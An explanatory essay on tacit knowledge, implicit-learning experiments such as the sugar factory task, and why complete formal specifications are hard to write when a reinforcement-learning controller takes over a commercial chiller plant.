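# Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Formal Specification in Controlling Critical Systems

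## What are tacit knowledge, formal specification and critical control?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but has not stated, and may be unable to state. A formal specification is a statement, in mathematics or logic, of what a system must and must not do. Critical systems, such as power stations, aircraft and hospital cooling, are those whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off a service that many depend on. When people hand control of a critical system to a machine, the machine works from the specification, whereas the people who ran the system before relied partly on knowledge that nobody had written down.

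In a large building's cooling plant, machines called chillers cool water, pumps send it round the building, and towers outside get rid of the heat. The operator, who runs the plant and can change its settings, decides how many chillers to run and picks the setpoints, which are target values that lower-level equipment then tries to hold, such as chilled water at 42°F (about 5.5°C). The operator wants to use as little electricity as possible, which is already difficult. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such plants that a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment firm Trane put under machine control. In mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but less than one when it needed 800.

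Some of the plant's limits are written down, such as the rule in the study that chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Operators also observe limits that nobody has written down. Suppose that on a quiet evening the cheapest choice is to shut down one of two running chillers. The operator decides against it because the chiller that would stay on has tripped twice this week. If it tripped again, the two-hour rule could delay restarting the other one, and there are patients in the clinic upstairs. No written rule forbids the shutdown, and the operator would probably not have mentioned this limit if asked that morning to list the plant's limits.

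### The plant as a specification

Whatever chooses the settings is the controller. It may be a person, a fixed program or an AI system. Most chiller plants run on a fixed program, known in the trade as the sequence of operations, with rules for when to turn equipment on and off and which setpoints to give it. Luo and colleagues let a learning controller take over from that program on alternate days. To do so they had to write the job down, roughly like this:

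maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  x ≤ aₜ ≤ y  and  c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …) ≤ u

The part after "maximise" is the objective, the quantity that a controller is told to make as large or as small as possible. Here rₜ is the energy that the plant uses in one five-minute step, with a minus sign in front, so that a larger sum means a smaller bill. E marks an expected value, and γ is a weight that can make later steps count for less. (In practice the team weighted all steps equally up to a fixed horizon, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.)

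The rest of the line holds the constraints, which are limits a controller must not cross while pursuing its objective. The symbol aₜ stands for twelve settings, each of which must stay between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. The sensor readings are sₜ, and c extracts from them a quantity such as the highest temperature over the coming minutes, which must stay below u. A controller can guarantee that its own settings stay within bounds, but it can only predict whether a later temperature will.

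An unstated constraint is a limit that matters and has no term in this formula. The evening with the unreliable chiller has none.

The formula also depends on claims about the physical world, called domain assumptions. A cap on sₜ protects the building only if the sensor's reading matches the temperature of the water. When a single chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared pipe downstream should give almost the same reading. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found that they did not always agree. Sensors drift, and their readings jump when somebody recalibrates them, so a reading can stay under the cap while the water temperature exceeds it.

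The learning controller was an optimiser, meaning that it searched for the action that scored best on its objective. At each step it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings within the bounds, predicted the energy use and 24 constrained readings for each, and discarded those likely to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising uncertain predictions, but occasionally tried a less certain one in order to learn. The predictions came from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding actions that score well on an objective. The team retrained the controller every day on the plant's own data. In three-month trials, it used about 9% less energy than the fixed program at one site and 13% less at the other.

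The building management system sat between the controller and the machinery, and its safety checks could alter an action before passing it on. These checks acted as an interlock, a simple, separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever command the controller sends. A simpler example is a switch that stops a chiller when its water gets close to freezing. However, someone has to anticipate a danger before building an interlock against it.

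Researchers in reinforcement learning call any controller of this sort an "agent", but "AI agent" now usually means an AI model, most often a language model, that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. In the same plant, an AI agent might query the sensors, send new setpoints to the building management system and read the maintenance log, where it could find a note about the chiller that keeps tripping. The controller that Luo and colleagues built took in 50 sensor measurements but did not read maintenance notes.

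### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of it is "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of cycling. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how it happens.

Polanyi bases his explanation on two kinds of awareness, which he calls "focal" and "subsidiary". A batsman has focal awareness of the ball, which he attends to, and subsidiary awareness of the feel of the bat, which he relies on. Polanyi argues that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a batsman who looks at the bat misses the stroke. People can describe what they attend to, but they know what they merely rely on only through its effect on the whole, and may be unable to identify it at all.

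We can also tell a familiar face from millions of others without being able to say how. Polanyi mentions that the British police kept a file of 550 slides of facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but that even then the picture was only one clue among several. He describes diagnosing a disease in a similar way. The textbook lists the symptoms, but the student still has to learn at the bedside what they look like.

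Polanyi's claim concerns what skilled people can tell, so it allows that someone could find out how cyclists balance. He acknowledges that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. His claim also leaves open how much operators can report, which is a matter for experiment. He answers the objection that people teach skills all the time by arguing that, to the extent that a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry it out, the teacher has not defined what the pupil is to do. A trainee operator who hears "don't run it too hard on a hot day" fills in what the instruction leaves undefined without noticing the gap, whereas a program that evaluates a formula has only the formula to work from.

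### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by watching scientists try to copy a new type of laser in the 1970s. None succeeded from written sources alone, and all those who did succeed had had personal contact with somebody who knew more. Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorts it into three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, according to why it has stayed tacit.

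Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what you need to know and so does not tell you. Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, gives a good example from a field study of two Canadian nuclear plants, one with an old analogue control room and one with somewhat more computer equipment. The researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal running and found techniques that no document described. Operators suppressed meaningless changes on their panels, made important readings stand out, and got information from the equipment in ways its designers had not planned. The published account, *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, reports strong consistencies in these strategies across the two plants, so they were not one person's habits.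 The researchers relied partly on observation, and perhaps the operators could not have described every technique unprompted. But nothing about the techniques prevented an outsider from learning them by watching and asking, and then writing them down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body. Suppose an operator at an analogue panel turns a knob to raise a flow to a set level, and eases off shortly before the needle gets there, by an amount that depends on how fast the needle is moving. If asked how much, the operator can only demonstrate. Collins holds that science can in principle spell out this kind of knowledge, even if the person who has it cannot use the result. He uses Polanyi's example of a cyclist, who corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that formula, though a robot with quick enough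 reactions might. Similarly, an engineer who logged the knob and needle positions for a week could probably write a rule for the operator's adjustments.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and individuals pick it up by living or working in the group. Collins gives the example of a master baker. He argues that a machine can do much of the baking, but that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what people in that society expect of bread. Part of such knowledge is a sense of when to break a rule. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says that the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, programs built by interviewing specialists and coding up their answers, failed tests of this sense. Control room operators know how far a temperature may drift before it counts as a failure of service, and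 that the answer differs between a lecture hall and a clinic. Luo and colleagues found that small violations of some limits were acceptable, but that it was very hard to get facility managers to put numbers on how bad a given violation would be. This fits Collins's account but does not prove it, since the managers had never had to express limits in this form and might get better at it with practice.

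Collins expects that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be explained, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius may change this tomorrow. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, likewise hold that as a scientific field develops, some of its tacit knowledge gets written down, but never all of it. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects the idea of collective tacit knowledge, held in common by a group, and offers a social account of understanding that doesn't need it.

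A different objection matters more for running a plant. Some of the laser builders succeeded because they had copied a short electrical lead from an earlier design, without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions why this should count as knowledge if nobody knew the length mattered. The objection seems right to me as philosophy of knowledge, but a plant can depend on similar habits.

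Operators may start two pumps in a certain order because their trainers did, and the order may protect a seal that nobody has thought about for twenty years. Interviews will not reveal this purpose, and a controller that changes the order will remove the protection.

### How a constraint goes unstated

Collins classifies tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. For specification writers, classifying missing constraints by what would reveal them is more useful. These constraints fall into three groups, which need different remedies.

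Sometimes the operator could state the limit in a sentence, but nobody asked because the engineer did not know that there was anything to ask about. Most relational knowledge is of this kind. Engineers can draw it out through interviews, a checklist from the last plant and a read through the incident reports. Collins adds that it comes out "a bit at a time", so a team that has stopped hearing new limits cannot be sure that it has heard them all.

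Sometimes experts can recognise a limit only case by case. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily say whether a given situation broke a constraint, but had great difficulty listing all the constraints in advance. More interviews will not help much here, because the question "what else?" gives the manager nothing to react to. The engineers have to supply the cases, for instance by showing the manager what the controller proposes to do and collecting objections. The manager can often give a reason for an objection, and that reason can become a new line in the specification. The method's weakness is that it covers only the cases somebody thought to show.

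Sometimes the expert cannot put the limit into words even with the case in front of them. The operator at the analogue panel eases off at the right moment every time but cannot state a rule for doing so. The engineers can record what the operator does and train a controller on those demonstrations, or measure what the operator is responding to and work out a rule themselves. If neither works, they can leave that part of the job to a person, or use an interlock to keep the plant well away from the region where the limit matters.

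Operators often can't tell which case applies. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, gives the example of a doctor examining a rash, who draws on all three of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge and experiences them in the same way. An operator who says "I just know" may not have been asked properly yet, or may have knowledge that no amount of asking will bring out. Asking takes little effort, so it is a sensible first step, but an operator's failure to mention a limit in an interview is poor evidence that none exists.

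## Do skilled operators know things they cannot say?

In a real plant, it is hard to tell whether an operator cannot state a limit or has simply not thought of it, because nobody has a full list of what the operator knows. Psychologists avoid this problem by building an artificial plant in the laboratory, where they know exactly what there is to learn and can compare how well people run the plant with how well they describe it. They are looking for implicit learning, which means learning the structure of something complicated, often without intending to, and then finding it hard to express what was learned.

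### The sugar factory

The best-known artificial plant comes from two Oxford psychologists, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. The player manages a simulated sugar factory and tries to make it produce 9,000 tons. In each round the player picks a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 and then sees the output, which is somewhere between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. The player never sees the equation behind it, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give as:

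Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, Pₜ is the output in thousands of tons, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous round's output. If the result is below 1 or above 12, the program uses the nearest limit. In about two rounds out of three, it also shifts the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random. Because of this noise, the experimenters counted anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target.

Suppose that the factory has just made 6,000 tons with 600 workers. A sensible player might go on like this:

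| Round | Last output (tons) | Workers | Equation | Noise | New output (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 18 − 6 = 12 | none | 12,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 700 | 14 − 12 = 2 | +1 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 900 | 18 − 3 = 15, capped at 12 | none | 12,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 900 | 18 − 12 = 6 | −1 | 5,000 |

The player wants 50% more sugar, so hires 50% more workers. That makes too much, so the player cuts the workforce. Output collapses, and the player goes back to 900 workers and stays there. So far, 900 workers have produced 12,000 tons twice and 5,000 tons once. The equation subtracts the previous round's output, so high output in one round lowers output in the next. After making 12,000 tons with 900 workers, the player should have hired more people, because 1,000 workers would have brought output to 8,000 tons.

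Even someone who knew the equation would sometimes miss. Since 2W is always even, the player can aim at exactly 9,000 tons only when the last output was an odd number of thousands. After an even number, the player has to aim at 8,000 or 10,000, and the noise then causes a miss in one round in three. In the long run, half of the rounds follow an odd output, so the best achievable average is about five hits in six rounds, or 25 out of 30. The students Buchner and colleagues tested averaged 7.6 in their first 30 rounds and about 9 in the next 30.

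Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments in which people controlled systems of this kind and then answered written questions about them. A typical question was how much a factory would make next if it had just made 6,000 tons with 600 workers and its workforce then rose to 900. (The answer is 12,000 tons.) Practice significantly improved people's control but not their answers. Verbal instruction improved only their answers. Talking aloud while working had no effect by itself, but it did improve control when combined with the instruction.

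Practice did not raise the questionnaire scores. This result is more interesting because instruction did raise them, which shows that the questionnaire could detect at least some learning.

People often fail to apply a rule they have been told, so it is less surprising that instruction did not help control. In a 1989 study of the same kind of task, Stanley and colleagues gave learners a rule that would have put them on target 83% of the time if they had followed it consistently, but they were on target about 60% of the time.

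### Why good players answer badly

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system well tended to do worse on the questions. They calculated ten correlations between the two scores across different conditions, on a scale from 1 (the scores rise together perfectly) to −1 (one falls perfectly as the other rises). Nine were negative, and the average was −0.31. Some psychologists took this as a sign that people have two competing ways of learning, only one of which produces knowledge they can report.

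Buchner and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They laid out the factory as a table with the twelve possible outputs down the side, the twelve workforces across the top and the next output in each of the 144 cells. A good player gets close to 9,000 tons and stays there, so they keep seeing the same few cells, while a poor player sees cells all over the table. The questions are drawn from the whole table, so the poor player is better prepared to answer them.

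To test this, they had 38 students at the University of Bonn play 60 rounds. In the second half, students who visited more cells spent fewer rounds on target (a correlation of −0.40) and later answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about cells they had visited and 39% of those about cells they had not.

The explanation was meant to account for a negative correlation between control and answers, but that correlation was only −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Buchner and colleagues suspected that a few students who had learned nothing, or had learned everything, were masking it. A statistical sorting set aside ten such students, and among the other 28 the correlation was −0.73. That figure is somewhat suspect because the sorting used the same two scores. The number of cells visited is better evidence because it played no part in the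 sorting. Among the 28, it correlated at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers.

A second experiment, with 81 students, partly contradicted their prediction. Some students got a new target in every block of rounds, which should have shown them more of the table and so improved their answers. They did see more cells, 39.5 on average against 31.1 for students whose target stayed the same, but they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. Buchner and colleagues think these students saw too many cells too rarely to remember them. If so, what people can report depends on what they have seen often enough to remember, and variety helps only up to a point.

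Buchner and colleagues limit their conclusion to the negative correlations and say it does not affect other evidence for two kinds of learning. But their reasoning might apply to the effect of practice, since a player who improves also spends more time in familiar cells.

The questionnaire had another weakness, which seems to me more serious. It was about what the factory would do next, so a player could do comparatively well with an easily stated strategy and still get no credit for it. Five of the 38 students said that the way to get 9,000 tons was to keep the workforce at about 900. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers every round, and found that they hit the target in 10.3 of 30 rounds on average, more than the real students typically managed. The simulated scores also ranged from 0 to 29 through luck alone, so one person's score over 30 rounds is weak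 evidence of what that person knows.

### Asking in other ways

People can also explain more of what they have learned when they were trying to find the rule. *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (Geddes, 1997) used a version of the task in which the player tries to control how friendly a simulated person is. Players with the usual goal of getting the person into a particular mood and keeping them there learned individual cases and could not state the rule. Players whose goal was to find the rule could state it.

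In a further experiment, some people watched another person's session with a goal of their own in mind. Geddes concluded that the goal had an effect beyond changing which cases people saw. A plant operator's goal is nearly always to keep a reading where it should be, so someone who has done that for twenty years may never have had a reason to look for the rule.

Learners may also become able to explain a skill only some time after they acquire it. Stanley and colleagues asked learners at intervals to give complete instructions for the task, and then had strangers follow the transcripts. After a learner suddenly improved, it took at least four more blocks of rounds before the learner's instructions began to help strangers. McGeorge and Burton, also in 1989, had a computer follow the strategies that 28 people described after 90 rounds of the sugar factory. Eleven of the strategies did at least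 as well as the people who had described them. In *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, Marescaux (1997) examined the sugar factory and found little evidence for a strong split between what people can do and what they can report.

The form of the question also matters, as experiments with artificial grammars show. People study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, review an experiment in which people judged 63% of new strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They then wrote down the rules they had used. When the researchers applied those rules mechanically, they judged 53% correctly. On that measure, the written rules captured about a quarter of people's advantage over guessing.

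In another experiment, people marked the part of each string that made it right or wrong. Their marks almost entirely accounted for their judgements. Knowledge that people leave out of a general description can therefore still be available to them when they look at a particular case.

Dienes and Berry accept that asking people for a free description is a weak test, partly because people may recall on a second attempt what they missed on the first. They report the sceptics' view that a fair test must cover exactly the knowledge the performance depends on and be sensitive enough to detect all of it. The sceptics found no demonstration of unconscious learning that met this standard. Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998) likewise wrote in *Implicit learning* that the consensus on whether people can learn without awareness was most likely "no", though there was a good deal of debate.

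Dienes and Berry prefer to test whether people know that they know. Someone who lacks this awareness may do better than chance while believing they are guessing, or may be no more confident when right than when wrong. Dienes and Berry thought the convincing evidence was still to come. Sævland and Norman later had 66 people play the sugar factory online and rate their confidence in each round (*Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, 2016). The players improved, but their ratings suggested they were not fully conscious of what they had learned. Even if an operator in this position could put the knowledge into words, they would be a poor interviewee, because people seldom volunteer what they take to be a guess.

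Some psychologists go further. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, argues that such knowledge is different in kind, and points out that much of it survives amnesia and that performance tends to collapse when experimenters alter the task. The dispute may never be fully settled, because to show that learning is implicit in the strict sense, a researcher has to prove that the learner has no awareness at all of what they learned, which *Implicit learning 50 years on* calls "an essentially intractable problem". Specification writers can work without an answer, but they need to know which questions bring the knowledge out and how much is still missing afterwards.

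### Operators thinking aloud

In real plants, researchers have mostly asked operators to say what they are thinking as they work. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, used the same method with people dividing electricity among five furnaces in a computer simulation of a steel melting shop. The steelworks could use only a fixed amount of electricity in each half-hour and paid heavy penalties for going over. Using less meant making less steel.

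A simple controller would cut the power whenever usage ran too high, and beginners did roughly the same. Experienced operators first checked whether one of the furnaces was about to finish a stage that needed a lot of power. If it was, the drop in its demand might make up for the excess, and they could leave the power alone and avoid disturbing the steel. Bainbridge could reconstruct this routine from what they said. About a dozen such routines accounted for most of the remarks in the recordings.

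The operators mainly left out their strategy and reasons. They said very little about why they moved from one routine to another, so Bainbridge had to infer this by trial and error from the order of their remarks. When they decided how large a change to make, they usually announced the decision without explaining it. Bainbridge suggests that decisions people have often made in similar circumstances become habitual, so people no longer consciously report them.

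Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, found larger gaps in recordings from the start-up of thermal power stations. The operators seldom read out numbers. They talked about the state of the plant or the next job, mentioned very little planning, and seemed simply to know where to look. Rasmussen considered that they might just have found it hard to keep talking for so long, but thought it more reasonable to assume that they were using mental processes they could not put into words. He wrote of the operator's "process feel", a subconscious model of how the plant behaves over time.

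Operators also kept track of the plant through whatever cues were convenient, such as the clicks of relays. Replacing the relays with silent electronics would remove this cue, and quite possibly nobody would have listed it as something the operators used.

The operators in Rasmussen's recordings may have said little about routine work because it no longer needed their attention. When an unfamiliar job came up during a start-up, the same operators began to describe their observations and reasoning in more detail. Rasmussen also analysed 40 recordings of technicians finding faults in electronic equipment, which contained detailed information about their methods. This is consistent with the explanation, but the technicians had a different job, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. According to *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), people who think aloud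 report the information they are attending to at that moment. Recordings would therefore reveal little about routines that no longer need attention, whether or not operators could describe them if stopped and asked.

Stopping the work to question people has drawbacks, and so does questioning them afterwards. *Verbal protocol accuracy in fault diagnosis* compared people who talked while diagnosing faults with people who explained themselves afterwards and people who worked in silence. Talking during the task slowed people considerably but did not change their accuracy or strategy, and it gave more valid information about their strategy than explaining afterwards did. Much of the sugar factory evidence comes from questions asked after the task, as does most of what engineers learn from interviews.

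Once operators have stated their rules for diagnosing faults, researchers can check how much of the operators' knowledge the rules capture. They can withhold most of the plant's readings, so that operators have to ask for the ones they want, and see whether the requests follow a coherent plan. They can also give the rules to novices and see whether the novices understand them. A rule such as "look for the pump that sounds wrong" would fail the second check, because a novice does not know which sounds are wrong.

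*Capturing symbolic expert knowledge for the development of industrial fault detection* (Young et al., 2022) still describes existing methods for eliciting engineers' knowledge as extremely time-consuming. It proposes a shared set of symbols that engineers can easily read and software can turn into diagnostic rules. This should make recording quicker, but engineers can still record only what they have noticed.

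### Which unstated constraints does this support?

The evidence is strongest for constraints that experts could state if somebody asked the right question. Geddes's pattern-seekers could state a rule that other players had missed, and Bainbridge got a dozen workable routines from people by only asking them to talk. There is also fair evidence for constraints that experts recognise only case by case. People in the grammar experiments were far better at pointing out what was wrong with a particular string than at writing down the rules. Similarly, the facility managers could object to a situation but could not list their constraints in advance.

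There is less evidence for constraints that nobody can put into words even with the case in front of them. The best candidate among operators is process feel, but Rasmussen inferred it from what they did not say. In the laboratory, researchers elicited much of the knowledge that had seemed unsayable by changing the question or waiting longer. But most of these experiments involved choosing numbers on a screen. They have little bearing on skills of hand and eye, such as easing off a knob as the needle rises, where wordless knowledge is more plausible.

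This evidence doesn't show how many safety limits operators leave out. Players in the sugar factory task have a target, face no hidden hazards and see their results after every round. An operator may meet a dangerous combination of faults once in ten years, or know about it only from a colleague's story, so practice in hitting a target is a poor model for knowledge of such hazards. Many of the experiments also involve only about an hour of play, whereas Rasmussen thought that operators build up their partly subconscious routines over a long period with a plant. If he was right, the most experienced operators may leave out the most when they describe an ordinary day's work.

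## Why is it hard to list every goal and constraint in advance?

An engineer who hands control of a real plant to a machine, unlike a player in the sugar factory, has to write down everything the plant must and must not do. Luo and colleagues recorded how they made such a list for the chiller-plant trials, where it went wrong and how they corrected it.

### The chiller-plant trials

One site was a university campus, where a single chiller plant cooled several buildings. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. To compare alternate days of the three-month trials fairly, the team discarded the two hours after each handover and matched hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The savings of about 9% and 13% are therefore reasonably convincing. The fixed programs had already been tuned for the project, so a neglected plant might save more. Savings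 were smaller in hot weather and at high load, perhaps because a controller has few choices when machines are running close to capacity.

The team needed a list of limits before the controller could start. They drew on earlier experience and numerous discussions with Trane and the facility managers to compile 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. The managers could judge situations but could not list every limit beforehand, so the team was still correcting the list during the trials.

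Even a limit that everybody agrees on can be hard to write down correctly. One of the constraints, on a temperature t₁, was:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Luo and colleagues do not define each symbol, but the formula resembles a common rule called outdoor reset, which allows warmer chilled water in mild weather. On that reading, o₁ is the outdoor temperature. The managers want water at l₁ when it is l₂ outside and at h₁ when it is h₂ outside, and the target changes linearly in between. The inner min and max keep the target from going beyond l₁ or h₁. The water may be up to 3 degrees warmer than the target, but never warmer than h₃.

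Suppose that the managers want 50°F water when it is 60°F outside, 44°F water when it is 90°F outside, and never anything above 52°F. The line then falls by 0.2°F for each degree outdoors:

| Outdoors (°F) | Straight line | After inner min and max | Plus 3 | Limit on t₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 51 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| 75 | 47 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 95 | 43 | 44 | 47 | 47 |

The symbols are easy to confuse. Someone might mistake h₁ for the higher water temperature and enter 50 for h₁ and 44 for l₁. The inner min can then never exceed 44, the max replaces it with 50, and the limit comes out at 52°F whatever the weather. On the 95°F day, the water could be 5°F too warm without breaking the written constraint, and the software would not report an error, even though the managers had stated the correct limit.

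The objective also needed care, because Luo and colleagues counted only the chiller plant's energy use and left out the fans that blow air around the building. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chiller but can increase energy use elsewhere. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated an office in Brisbane and found that warmer water had to flow faster to do the same cooling. Above about 8°C (46°F), the pump reached full speed and the fan had to work harder as well. Two common rules for raising the water temperature used slightly more energy than leaving it unchanged. A controller whose objective covers only the plant could therefore reduce the plant's energy use partly by increasing the fans', although the limits on water temperature restrict this effect.

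The trials did not lead directly to learning controllers in most large buildings. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes them as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. In January 2025 Trane bought BrainBox AI, which makes software that runs heating and cooling systems. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports that this software cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses and that more than 30 further sites are planned. The 15% figure comes from the companies themselves and does not show how the 2022 controller would have performed over several years.

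*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) found that advanced control still had little real-world use and that 46 of 80 field demonstrations in commercial buildings controlled only part of a building. None of the 46 accounted for heat flowing in from the rooms next door. In the paper's worked example, the controlled room appears to save 18%, but the whole building saves about 1.5%. The chiller trials controlled a whole plant, so this error doesn't affect them.

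### Limits that were too tight

Many of the mistakes in the list were limits that were too tight rather than missing. At some steps no action satisfied every constraint, so control went back to the fixed program while the team looked for the conflicting constraints. The team also regularly compared the controller's choices with the program's. Several times they found that the program had taken an action that the controller would also have taken if the list had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

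The fixed program also broke some of the stated limits on sensor readings, and it stayed within them about as often as the learning controller did. Luo and colleagues concluded that at least some of the limits were wrong. This seems likely, because the managers had written them for the new controller and had never applied them to the old program. Another possible explanation is that the old program had been running the plant badly.

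Missing limits weren't necessarily rare. A limit that is too tight is easy to notice because the controller gets stuck, the savings disappear, or the old program violates it. People notice a missing limit only if the controller does something harmful and somebody traces the harm to the lack of a limit. Some harm, such as extra wear on a bearing, might take longer than three months to appear.

To look for missing limits, a team could list the actions that the new controller takes and the old program never took. But these actions also produce the energy savings. In the trials, the controller often cooled the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers more than the program did, which used more energy in the towers but less in the plant as a whole. The team therefore cannot ban every new action, and somebody who knows the plant has to judge each one.

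### Exceptions

Lists stay incomplete partly because exceptions have exceptions. The two-hour rule on switching chillers protects the machines from wear. An operator would break it if a chiller started leaking refrigerant, so the engineer adds an exception for leak alarms. But the alarm might also go off whenever somebody cleans the plant room with a certain solvent, so the exception needs its own exception, which should not apply if there is a real leak on cleaning day. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Each condition is easy to state once somebody has thought of it, but the engineer cannot know whether the list is complete.

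*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that if-then rules have the wrong structure to capture skill, however many rules somebody writes, because skilled people respond to many quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. The cooling towers seem to be a good example. The best water temperature depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. The fixed program used coarse rules to set it, while the learning controller made finer adjustments.

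However, a formal specification can be a continuous formula instead of a set of if-then rules, as with the outdoor reset formula and the equation for the cyclist's curve. A coarse rule may also perform almost as well as the best possible settings. Zhao and colleagues tested a rule that aims to keep the tower water 4°C above the wet-bulb temperature, which is roughly the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. The best settings found by an exhaustive hour-by-hour search used only 1.3% less energy than this rule. In another of their simulations, of cooling a building in advance while electricity was cheap, a hand-tuned rule saved 12.0% and a learning controller saved 5.6%. The simulated plants were small, but the results fit the experience of engineers who turned cement-kiln operators' rules of thumb into working controllers.

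A few good rules can be nearly enough for saving energy, but not for enforcing limits. A rule that is wrong for one hour a year wastes almost no energy if it concerns efficiency, but could do serious harm if it concerns a refrigerant leak.

### Trade-offs without a price

Since small violations of the sensor limits were acceptable, an obvious approach was to penalize the controller for them. Suppose that letting the water drift one degree over its cap for an hour would save 20 kilowatt-hours. The controller lets the water drift if the penalty is 15 kilowatt-hours, but not if it is 25. Somebody therefore has to decide how much electricity an hour of slightly warm water is worth, and the managers struggled to give numbers like that.

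The team could not make the limits absolute either, because no controller can guarantee a future temperature. They used a safety margin instead. Ten neural networks predicted the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes, and the controller kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, u is the cap and α was set to 1. With a cap of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, an action passes if σ is 0.5 and fails if σ is 1. This method doesn't need a price, but it treats every predicted violation as equally unacceptable, which the managers did not believe. Somebody also had to choose how large an actual violation would be enough to hand the plant back to the fixed program.

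A count of violations has the same weakness. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian campus, a learning controller ran the chillers below their minimum load more often than a rule-based controller did, but only briefly, when the campus needed very little cooling. Whether this was worse depends on how much a brief dip harms a chiller, which the number of dips does not show.

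Perhaps the managers had a price in mind but could not express it. Engineers might then infer it from what the managers had been willing to pay for in the past, such as running a second chiller to protect the clinic. Or there may have been no price to infer. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, call the first situation "normative uncertainty", where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, and the second "normative indeterminacy", where the people concerned have not settled on a standard. They borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal, because they are good in such different ways. The comfort of the clinic's patients and a lower electricity bill for the landlord may be on a par.

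The trials cannot show which situation the managers were in. One test would be to ask the same managers again after some practice, and to ask the tenants too. If the answers converged, better interviewing would solve the problem. If they did not, the engineers would be choosing a price on other people's behalf whenever they entered a number. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the people affected should have a say in such choices.

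### Interaction, change and scattered knowledge

Constraints that are sensible individually can still conflict with each other. For example, a facility might have three rules for the pumps that send water to its cooling towers. Each running pump must carry at least 1,000 gallons a minute, two chillers need at least two pumps, and in mild weather the total flow must stay below 1,800 gallons a minute. On most days, all three rules can be met. On a mild day with two chillers running, the first two rules require at least 2,000 gallons a minute, which exceeds the mild-weather limit. A list of 83 constraints contains 91,881 different sets of three, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

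If the constraints are written mathematically, formal methods software can check them before the controller goes live, searching for situations in which no action satisfies all of them. The software cannot determine which constraint to relax, because that depends on what each constraint is for, which its mathematical statement usually leaves out.

A list can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues describe how scale, dirt and corrosion gradually reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, until somebody cleans it and its efficiency jumps back up. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned the controller's choices into commands. A rule about how much load one chiller can take might therefore become wrong within a few months.

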